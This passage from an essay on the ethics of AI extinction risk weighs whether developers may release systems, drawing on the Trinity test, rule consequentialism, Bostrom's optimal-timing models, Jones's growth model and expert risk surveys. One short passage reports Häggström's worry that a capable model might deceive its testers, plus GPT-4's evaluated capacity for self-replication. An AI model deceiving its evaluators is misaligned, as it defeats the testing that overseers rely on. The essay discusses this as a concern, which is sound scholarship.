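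If we judge the test by the evidence rather than its result, we have to ask whose evidence counts. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. If so, the explosion was safe given Bethe's evidence, but given Compton's it carried some risk of killing everyone. But Compton could have asked to see Bethe's work. It seems fairer to judge the project by what its physicists knew between them, and that evidence strongly suggested the atmosphere was safe. We might still be alarmed by Compton if he really was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world.

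The reasons for taking the risk had also changed by then. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* says the test was hurried in July because Harry Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had a working bomb. Anyone who had accepted a risk in 1942 for fear of Hitler ought to have asked whether Potsdam justified it too. Likewise, a developer who accepts a risk to stay ahead of a reckless competitor has to reconsider if the competitor gives up.

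### What a developer can count as evidence

Prospectivists disagree about whose view of the evidence counts. Jackson goes by what the agent believes. Mason objects that the agent's beliefs could be crazy, but she also rejects going by what a perfectly rational person would believe, because real people can't meet that standard. She instead goes by what a reasonable agent would believe, someone who is good enough at estimating probabilities without being exceptional. On this view, a developer can't make a release permissible by convincing herself that it is safe.

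Jill may also be ignorant of something she could have found out. Suppose John's blood type determines which drug will cure him, and Jill can order a blood test. She now has a fourth option: test him first, then give him the right drug. This is worth 100 minus the loss from the test's price and delay, so it beats drug A if that loss is less than 24. If the loss is small and Jill skips the test, she can't defend herself by saying that A was the best of the three drugs on her evidence, because she also had evidence that the test was worth ordering.

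If John needs treatment immediately and it is too late for the test, Jill should give him drug A. She was wrong not to order the test earlier. Similarly, the driver with the bad brakes can do nothing by the time he sees the child. But a developer who has skipped her safety tests can usually still postpone the release and run them, so she has little excuse for going ahead without them.

How long she should keep testing depends on how much harm the delay would do and how much she is likely to learn. The physicists would have needed an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion directly, and waiting for one might have taken years. But they could show that the reaction would die out even on a pessimistic assumption about what they hadn't measured. Tests of an AI model's behavior don't provide an argument like that. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model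 will meet, and that a capable enough model might deceive its testers. He compares the Konopinski report with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources. OpenAI called for further research but released the model anyway.

A clean record is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. Suppose a company has released ten models without a disaster. The chance of that record was about 90 percent if each release had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and about 35 percent if each had a 10 percent chance. The record is therefore less than three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, and it may be poor evidence about the next model if that model is far more capable.

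Kent found physicists making a related mistake about a particle collider at Brookhaven. Some had feared that it might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. One group argued from astronomical observations that the chance of this over ten years was below two in a hundred million, and described the collider as safe. Kent replied that this bound still allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The true risk might have been far smaller, but the observations alone couldn't show this. Similarly, if a developer's tests can reveal only fairly large dangers, passing them doesn't show that the remaining danger is small enough.

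### Single acts and general policies

So far we have judged one decision at a time. *Mill's Utilitarianism* quotes Mill's remark that judging an individual action means applying a law to a particular case. Rule consequentialists develop this idea, holding that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Like Kant, they ask us to imagine everyone following the same principle, but they then consider how well people would fare.

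It might be best for Mason to speed through the junction on one night. But if every driver were allowed to do this whenever she thought the road was empty, some would be wrong and people would die. A rule that lets companies release a system whenever their own staff are confident in it has the same weakness, since the staff may stand to lose money or reputation. For physics experiments, Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable level of risk well in advance and involving experts with no stake in the experiment.

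A policy covering many releases can also require a much lower risk for each than would seem acceptable for a single release. We saw that 35 releases, each with a 2 percent risk of extinction, would more likely than not end in extinction. Keeping the total risk to 2 percent across 35 releases with equal and independent risks would limit each to about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. A company that considers only its own release could easily exceed this limit while thinking it had been careful.

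The usual objection to rule consequentialism is that breaking a good rule sometimes does more good than keeping it. Someone who keeps the rule anyway seems to care more about the rule than about the people it is supposed to protect. A rule consequentialist can reply that people who think they have found an exception are often mistaken, especially when they would profit from one. This is a good reason to follow the rule in doubtful cases, but it is less convincing in the rare case where breaking the rule would clearly save lives.

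Consequentialists who judge single acts can accept much of this. If a company's release will make its competitors hurry, or make the next release harder to refuse, the company should include those effects in the outcomes it expects. They can also advise developers to keep to a fixed limit, on the grounds that developers who trust their own judgment each time will make more mistakes. They would still say that a developer acts rightly in breaking the limit once if she has good evidence that this will do more good than harm, counting its effects on everyone else.

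## Expected benefits and risks for people now alive

If expected outcomes decide whether a developer may take a risk, the answer depends largely on what would happen to people without her system. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that for people alive today, the benefits could outweigh even a very large risk. He adopts a person-affecting view, counting only gains and losses to existing people, and leaves future generations for later work.

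### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to say, as critics often do, that AI developers are playing Russian roulette with humanity, because we aren't safe if nobody develops advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and the rest of us will eventually die too. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

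He prefers to compare humanity with a patient who has severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health. So it can make sense to operate even though the day of the surgery is by far the most dangerous of his year. How much risk he should accept depends on how long he would live with and without the operation, and on whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

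Bostrom compares ordinary mortality to a disease and superintelligence to an operation. He expects that a superintelligence that did what we wanted could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. But a patient can agree to his own operation and risks only his own life, while developing superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to it.

### How Bostrom gets to 97 percent

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

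Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

Launching advanced AI raises the life expectancy of people now alive unless the risk of extinction is about 97 percent or more. Even at a risk of 90 percent, they could expect to live another 140 years, more than three times what they can expect now.

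The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, we get 97 percent again.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, so that they can expect 60 more years instead of 40. Then m₁ is 1/60, and the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If all 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be 67 percent. Both limits are higher than Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go really badly.

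Bostrom denies that a risk is acceptable just because it falls below these limits. In reply to a critic, he explained that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. The model does not account for how the gains and losses are distributed, for example.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that we can also read the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The critic noticed that the formula then can't distinguish a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone from one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would call the second launch mass murder. Bostrom answered that there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the totals are the same. He added that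 some people object to such unequal outcomes. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on considerations that the formula leaves out. If it matters how we bring deaths about, as Thomson and the defenders of double effect believe, a launch could raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong.

### Whether later years are worth as much

In the simple model, a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as good as a life of 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people value extra years this way. Few of us would accept a coin flip that doubles our remaining lifespan on heads and kills us on tails, even though it leaves our life expectancy unchanged.

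To allow for this, he borrows a standard formula from economics:

u(L) = L^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

L is the number of years a person gets, u is how much they are worth to her, and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. Economists call γ the curvature. If it is 0, every year counts the same. If it is between 0 and 1, launching now beats never launching when

x < 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

Bostrom takes 0.26 as a typical value for this curvature, based on studies in health economics. The limit is then 1 − (1/35)^0.74, or about 93 percent. Someone with this curvature would refuse the coin flip unless the chance of heads was at least 60 percent, but she would still take any risk below that limit to multiply her lifespan by 35. With a curvature of 0.8, the limit falls to 1 − (1/35)^0.2, or about 51 percent, and she would flip the coin only if the chance of heads was at least 87 percent.

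A curvature of 0.8 is well above the range of 0.15 to 0.35 that Bostrom takes from these studies. But the participants were presumably thinking about lifespans they might actually have, so their answers may be weak evidence of how much anyone would value her nine-hundredth year.

Bostrom also considers the view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that even old and ill people usually want to go on living, though it doesn't show they would want another thousand years.

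Discounting future benefits makes a bigger difference. If people discount them at 3 percent a year, the value of a life in Bostrom's model is 1 divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. This makes 40 years of life expectancy worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years worth only about 33. A successful launch then makes life about 1.8 times as valuable, rather than 35 times, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44 percent.

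The table combines some of these assumptions, with no change in the quality of life.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | How people value extra years | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Every year counts equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years | Curvature 0.26 | 93% |
| 1,400 years | Curvature 0.8 | 51% |
| 1,400 years | Discount rate of 3% | 44% |
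| 60 years | Every year counts equally | 33% |
| 60 years | Curvature 0.26 | 26% |
| 60 years | Curvature 0.8 | 8% |

### Waiting for a safer launch

All of these limits come from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. If developers can wait and make the system safer, the relevant comparison is between launching now and launching later. Similarly, a patient who would accept a 50 percent risk of dying in surgery should still check whether a better surgeon will be available next week.

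Bostrom's next model allows for delay. Suppose that launching today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and that safety research reduces this risk by a fraction g each year. After t years, the risk is p₀(1 − g)^t. But some people will have died in the meantime. The expected remaining life of someone alive today is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀(1 − g)^t)/m₁.

The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she can then expect. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g). After that, the gain in safety from waiting is too small to make up for her chance of dying of ordinary causes before the launch. If the risk is already below this level, an immediate launch is best for her.

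If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, then under the formula the time to launch is when it reaches 19 percent, which takes a little over nine years.

| Launch date | Risk of extinction at launch | People now alive who survive until then | Life expectancy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 years |
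| After 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 years |
| After 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 years |
| Never | None | – | 40 years |

Launching now looks far better than never launching, but it lowers people's life expectancy by about 210 years compared with waiting nine years. So a developer can't defend a launch on the grounds that 50 percent is far below 97 percent. That would be like a doctor defending her choice to give John drug B because it was better than an even worse treatment, when she could have given him drug A.

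The best delay depends on how fast safety improves. In the model, if the risk falls by 90 percent a year, people should wait less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately at a risk of 50 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Discounting usually lengthens the wait. For our example, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 11.3 years at a discount rate of 3 percent. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years, because people want the better life to begin sooner.

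The model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, which would mean about 550,000 deaths a day in a population of eight billion, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. The rate is too high because the model treats people with 40 years left as equally likely to die in any year, when most of them will die towards the end of that period. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, which fits the actual number of deaths, the same formula gives an optimal wait of about 20 years and a risk at launch of about 6 percent. People now alive will die at a faster rate as they get older, so the best launch date is probably between nine and 20 years away.

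### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligent system is built. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real one, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with their research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, after which improvements become harder to find.

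This makes a short pause after the system is built especially valuable. Suppose its risk is 20 percent when developers finish it, and a year of tests and repairs halves that. On Bostrom's assumptions, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year, but the risk of extinction falls by 10 percentage points, so the pause is worth it. If another year would only reduce the risk from 10 percent to 9, people should not wait. In a wide range of scenarios, he finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly, then slow down before they deploy the system. In many of his scenarios, it would even be best to speed up development before the pause.

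In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The riskier the system, the more likely it is to fail each test. They do best by launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Bostrom says the value of testing depends crucially on whether developers let the results affect when they launch. A company that has already announced its release date may find this hard.

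He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by becoming a permanent ban. Building the system quickly and then pausing before release is appealing only if the developers are able to stop. If they rush to build it and then release it without pausing, they miss both the safety research they could have done earlier and the benefits of studying the finished system.

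### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year we use it, a risk he says he made up to illustrate the trade-off. People in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything is as bad as losing about 6 percent of consumption. Using the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

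How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a curvature that applies to how much people consume, whereas Bostrom's applies to how long they live. If Jones's curvature is 1, the value of life rises very slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, despite a one in three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case, because the risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption from the start.

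In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. If everyone survives, the economy grows at 10 percent a year, compared with 2 percent without AI. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in each case.

| Curvature for consumption | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved |
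|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when the curvature is 2 or 3, because there is an upper limit to how good consumption can make a year of life, and Americans with average incomes are already fairly close to it. This limit doesn't apply to living longer, which gives people more good years instead of making each year a little better. With a curvature of 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent, so most of the 29 percent in the table comes from longer lives.

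Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who will be born later, but births affect his calculations only by partly offsetting his discount rate. He would get the same table by counting only people now alive and discounting their future years at 1 percent.

In a later paper, Jones cites expert estimates of existential risk that average more than 10 percent, depending on the exact question. With a curvature of 2 or 3, greater wealth alone would fall far short of justifying a risk this large, but much longer lives might justify it. A developer who says the benefits justify the risk therefore needs to explain which benefits she means. On these assumptions, an AI that makes everyone richer and automates office work could justify only a small risk of extinction.

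She also can't combine the benefits of an extremely powerful system with the risks of a modest one, because a system too weak to threaten anyone may also be too weak to reverse ageing. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Jones as saying that the world in which AI greatly speeds up innovation may also be the one in which the existential risks are real.

Jones does not model making AI safer before using it, though he says delay may be best if the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to include pauses. In an August 2025 correction, he reports that his original code contained an error and that pausing is the best choice under some of his assumptions.

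### How many extra years, and for whom

Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative estimate, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to ageing. But the estimate is conservative only if we assume that AI will succeed in reversing human ageing. Nobody has done this yet, and even a powerful AI might need decades of clinical trials to learn how.

Ordinary medicine or more limited AI systems might be able to slow ageing without superintelligence, and people could then wait much longer for a safe launch. In our example, if other advances doubled our remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay would rise from about nine years to fifteen, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 10. Bostrom accepts this point, and says that if we were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense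 to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so we can't tell from his main results whether a developer should work on narrow medical systems first.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the benefits are distributed. Suppose only one person in ten could get the treatment and everyone else still had 40 years left. Life expectancy after a successful launch would average 176 years, so the formula would allow a risk of up to 77 percent, even though nine in ten people would be risking their lives for no extra years.

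Even if everyone gets the treatment, people will disagree about when to launch. In our example, the best launch date is about four months away for someone with 10 years left to live, and almost 13 years away for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If we give extra weight to the worst off, as many moral philosophers think we should, this is a serious reason to launch sooner. But this argument depends on the treatment reaching poor people in time, which many medicines fail to do today.

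The models also treat death as the worst possible result. If a failed launch left people alive but enslaved, that could be worse for them than dying. If this outcome were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, launching now would be better than never launching only when the risk of failure was below about 49 percent, rather than about 97 percent.

### What people actually want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that Bostrom's calculations depend almost entirely on people's wellbeing and ignore most of what they actually want. He doubts that an average person, if asked, would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks she would be more likely to find the question absurd.

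Häggström offers no survey to support this, and people who laugh at the idea of living to 1,000 might still accept every treatment that kept them alive for another year. In the study of older patients, the people who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients wanted to go on living. Häggström could be making the same mistake about the rest of us. Bostrom could also be wrong about what people want, and the researchers learned the patients' wishes only by asking them.

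Häggström calls it paternalism to claim, as a defender of the calculations might, that people who reject the gamble are confused about what they really want. He isn't against all paternalism, but he rejects a version that would give people very long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing them. A doctor can tell a patient that surgery would raise his life expectancy, but if he still refuses, she can't operate on the grounds that he has misunderstood his own preferences.

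Bostrom considers that people care about each other. An old woman might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose. But young people also love their parents and grandparents, who can't wait as long, and he thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive now, and that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations.

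Häggström also suspects that Bostrom's restriction to existing people serves as a "deniability clause". If readers object to the reckless policies that the paper seems to support, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one view implies. Bostrom does state that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but readers can easily miss this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his newsletter summary of the argument with the claim that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). Clark was describing Bostrom's view and not necessarily his own, but the heading presents a conditional result as a recommendation.

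Many people alive now want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and we can take this preference into account without counting anyone who doesn't yet exist. The preference doesn't have to be very strong to change the result. In the example of a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching after 20 years instead of 9.4 would reduce life expectancy from 910 years to 813, but also reduce the risk of extinction from 19 percent to 6 percent. Someone who would give up about a tenth of her own expected years for that reduction in risk should prefer the later date.

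## Future generations, uncertain probabilities and the burden of proof

A person who wants humanity to outlive her gives future generations some weight, but only because she happens to care about them. Many philosophers think future lives count whether or not anyone now cares about them. If they are right, the worst thing about extinction may be that nobody will live after us, and a developer who weighs only gains and losses to people alive today leaves out most of what she is risking.

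### Counting people who may never exist

A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström also counts the people who would have lived later. By an estimate of Bostrom's that he calls conservative, Earth could still be home to 10¹⁶ future people, more than a million for each person alive now.

10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10,000,000,000

If we count future people, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected loss of ten billion lives, which is more than the present population. That makes it worse than a disaster that is certain to kill seven billion people but leaves enough survivors to rebuild.

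Long before his recent paper on people now alive, Bostrom (2003) counted future people and reached a very different conclusion. He began by noting that our part of the universe contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each of them, every second we delay settling there would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. A utilitarian would therefore seem, at first, to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

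Galaxies last for billions of years, so hurrying technological development gains only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. We can get his figure by supposing that the future lasts a billion years and that each year is equally valuable, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

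This greatly affects when a developer should launch. In the earlier example, where a 50 percent risk fell by a tenth each year, waiting about nine years was best for people now alive. If we count a billion years of future people, the best wait is about 170 years. By then, the risk is around one in 100 million and everyone alive today has died. The best wait is shorter if other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime and a successful launch would end them. If those dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, the best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1 percent.

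In the same paper, Bostrom considered how a person-affecting utilitarian might reply. For her, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who exist, by an average of about 40 years. That would be a huge disaster, but he thought it comparable to ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease. She also has a reason to hurry, because advanced technology can save people now alive only if it arrives in time, so she faces the trade-off in his 2026 models.

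Others, such as Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". This is hard to dispute, since a couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they would have had. But an outcome can be bad without wronging anyone. If everyone alive freely agreed to have no children and humanity ended peacefully, nobody would have a complaint, yet many people would think that something terrible had happened.

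Jecker and colleagues also worry that longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, could justify sacrificing the rights of people alive now. For example, if 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten billion is worth a million lives. A government that acted on this calculation could let a million people die for a safety measure that would almost certainly make no difference.

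### Very small probabilities

Calculations like this remind philosophers of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Many people suspect that the argument is flawed but disagree about how.

Häggström's more ordinary example is crossing a street, which has some chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He guesses that the chance is greater than 10⁻³⁰. Bostrom's largest estimates of how many people could one day live are so big that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of losing them amounts to trillions of expected deaths, so taking these numbers literally would make even everyday actions hard to justify.

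One reply is that staying at home could also start a catastrophe, and crossing the street could prevent one. If we have no more reason to expect an act to start a catastrophe than to prevent one, these tiny chances cancel out. The reply doesn't help a developer much, since she has particular reasons to think her system might be dangerous.

If we instead ignored any probability below a fixed limit, such as one in a million, a developer could divide a project with a one-in-a-thousand risk into 2,000 steps, each with a risk of about one in two million, and ignore the risk of every step. To prevent this, we would need a separate rule for deciding which steps belong to the same project.

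Most estimates of the risk from AI are far too large for this problem to arise. A 5 percent risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. Häggström therefore considers arguing about future generations an impractical detour. He asks why we should debate people a million years from now when AI might kill us and everyone we love by 2030.

He would be right if people alive today had only their lives to lose, but on Bostrom's assumptions they also have more than a thousand years of life to gain. If a 5 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best for people now alive under Bostrom's model, but waiting nearly 150 years is best once a billion years of future people are counted. So someone who accepts Bostrom's optimism about the benefits still has to decide whether future people count.

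### The Faust parameter

Perhaps we should ask people how large a risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, admitted that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

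Aaronson's main reason was curiosity. He thinks a language model smart enough to be terrifying could also prove theorems that we can't, and might explain what came before the Big Bang. But a 2 percent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. It is much harder to justify imposing a 2 percent risk of death on people who don't care about the Big Bang than on someone who would gladly accept it to learn the answer.

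Häggström attributes a different reason to Aaronson, that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. This is closer to what Aaronson wrote a little later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* There he estimated a chance of around 2 percent that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in causing human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

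Aaronson's two figures of 2 percent are easy to confuse. One is the risk he would accept, which is his Faust parameter, and the other was his estimate of the actual risk. Someone who would accept a 2 percent risk can still want to stop AI development because she believes the actual risk is 20 percent. Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the current risk.

The hope that AI will save us from other dangers is a better reason to build it than curiosity, but it depends on whether AI removes more risk than it adds. Suppose that other dangers carry a 10 percent risk of extinction this century, and that AI would remove a third of it. If AI adds a 2 percent risk of its own, the total falls to about 8.5 percent, but if it adds 5 percent, the total rises to about 11 percent.

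Aaronson didn't claim much precision for his estimate. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had found a compromise between friends who thought a sane figure was about 50 percent and friends who thought it was about 0.1 percent. He took the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two numbers), about 2.2 percent, so that both groups would sneer at him equally. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he admitted that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and said that "the least I can do is update". His 2023 figures may therefore no longer reflect his view.

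### How risks add up

Häggström warns against using a Faust parameter to judge one release at a time, because 35 releases that each carry a 2 percent risk of extinction would more likely than not end in extinction. Smaller risks add up too, as the table shows for releases whose risks are independent.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
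| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.35% | 1% |

The risks may not be independent. Suppose every company uses the same safety method, and there is a 2 percent chance that the method has a flaw that would make even the first system fatal. If the first release goes well, the method has no such flaw, and later releases add nothing to the risk. The total risk stays at 2 percent however many systems the companies release.

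However, it seems more likely that newer systems will be more dangerous because they can do more. Suppose the first release has a risk of 0.1 percent and the risk doubles with each release. Someone who judged each release separately and accepted any risk below 2 percent would accept the first five, though their combined risk is about 3 percent. The combined risk passes 50 percent at the tenth release.

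It makes more sense to apply a Faust parameter to the whole course of AI development, across all companies, than to each release. We would have to set the limit in advance and keep to it. If people accept a new 2 percent risk each time they survive the last one, they are again judging each release separately.

### What experts think the risk is

Most of the probabilities so far have been illustrative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, all published in leading AI journals or conferences, to a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts first ran the survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

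*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 question in which AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts worded the question in several ways, and DailyAI reports that 38 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome this bad.

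If we have no idea which researchers to trust and treat each as equally likely to be right, we should use the mean of their probability estimates. People usually quote the median, which may be the wrong number for a decision.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked a panel of AI experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), their answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical work.

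| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |

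The two surveys measure different things. A catastrophe that killed a billion people and left seven billion free would count only in the second, while an AI takeover that killed no one would count only in the first. A developer of advanced AI should also pay more attention to the rapid scenario, because she is trying to bring it about.

The institute's figures give some evidence about whether AI will save us from other dangers. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes roughly 30 percent of the total risk to AI. Since the risk from AI is 2 percent in that case, the total should be around 7 percent, though medians don't combine exactly. So the experts seem to think that rapid progress would make the world more dangerous overall, even if it helps to prevent other disasters.

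All such figures depend on who answers the question and how it is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field, and that different wordings produce substantially different results. Researchers' views can also change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, their median estimate of the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. When organisers asked the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University almost the same question about extinction, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, though people who attend such events are probably more worried about AI risk than most.

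*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers are weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from what people have written about it. For the same reason, their agreement with human experts does little to confirm the experts' estimates.

Experts have been badly wrong about unprecedented disasters. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann, an architect of American nuclear strategy, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. The absence of a war doesn't show that Kennedy was wrong, since a war with a probability of one third usually doesn't happen.

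### Reasons to think the estimates are too high

Some critics doubt that these numbers mean anything. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. For example, some authors assumed that AI would become dangerous when it became conscious, without explaining how that would happen. Bareis and colleagues would rather study how people build and use AI now, including the power of the big technology companies.

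Their findings are a good reason not to trust a number just because it appears in a journal. But they searched for papers in September 2024 and, as they mention, excluded the blogs, books and commentaries that dominate this debate, so they may have missed some of the better arguments. Even if every argument for a 10 percent risk were bad, this wouldn't show that the risk was 1 percent.

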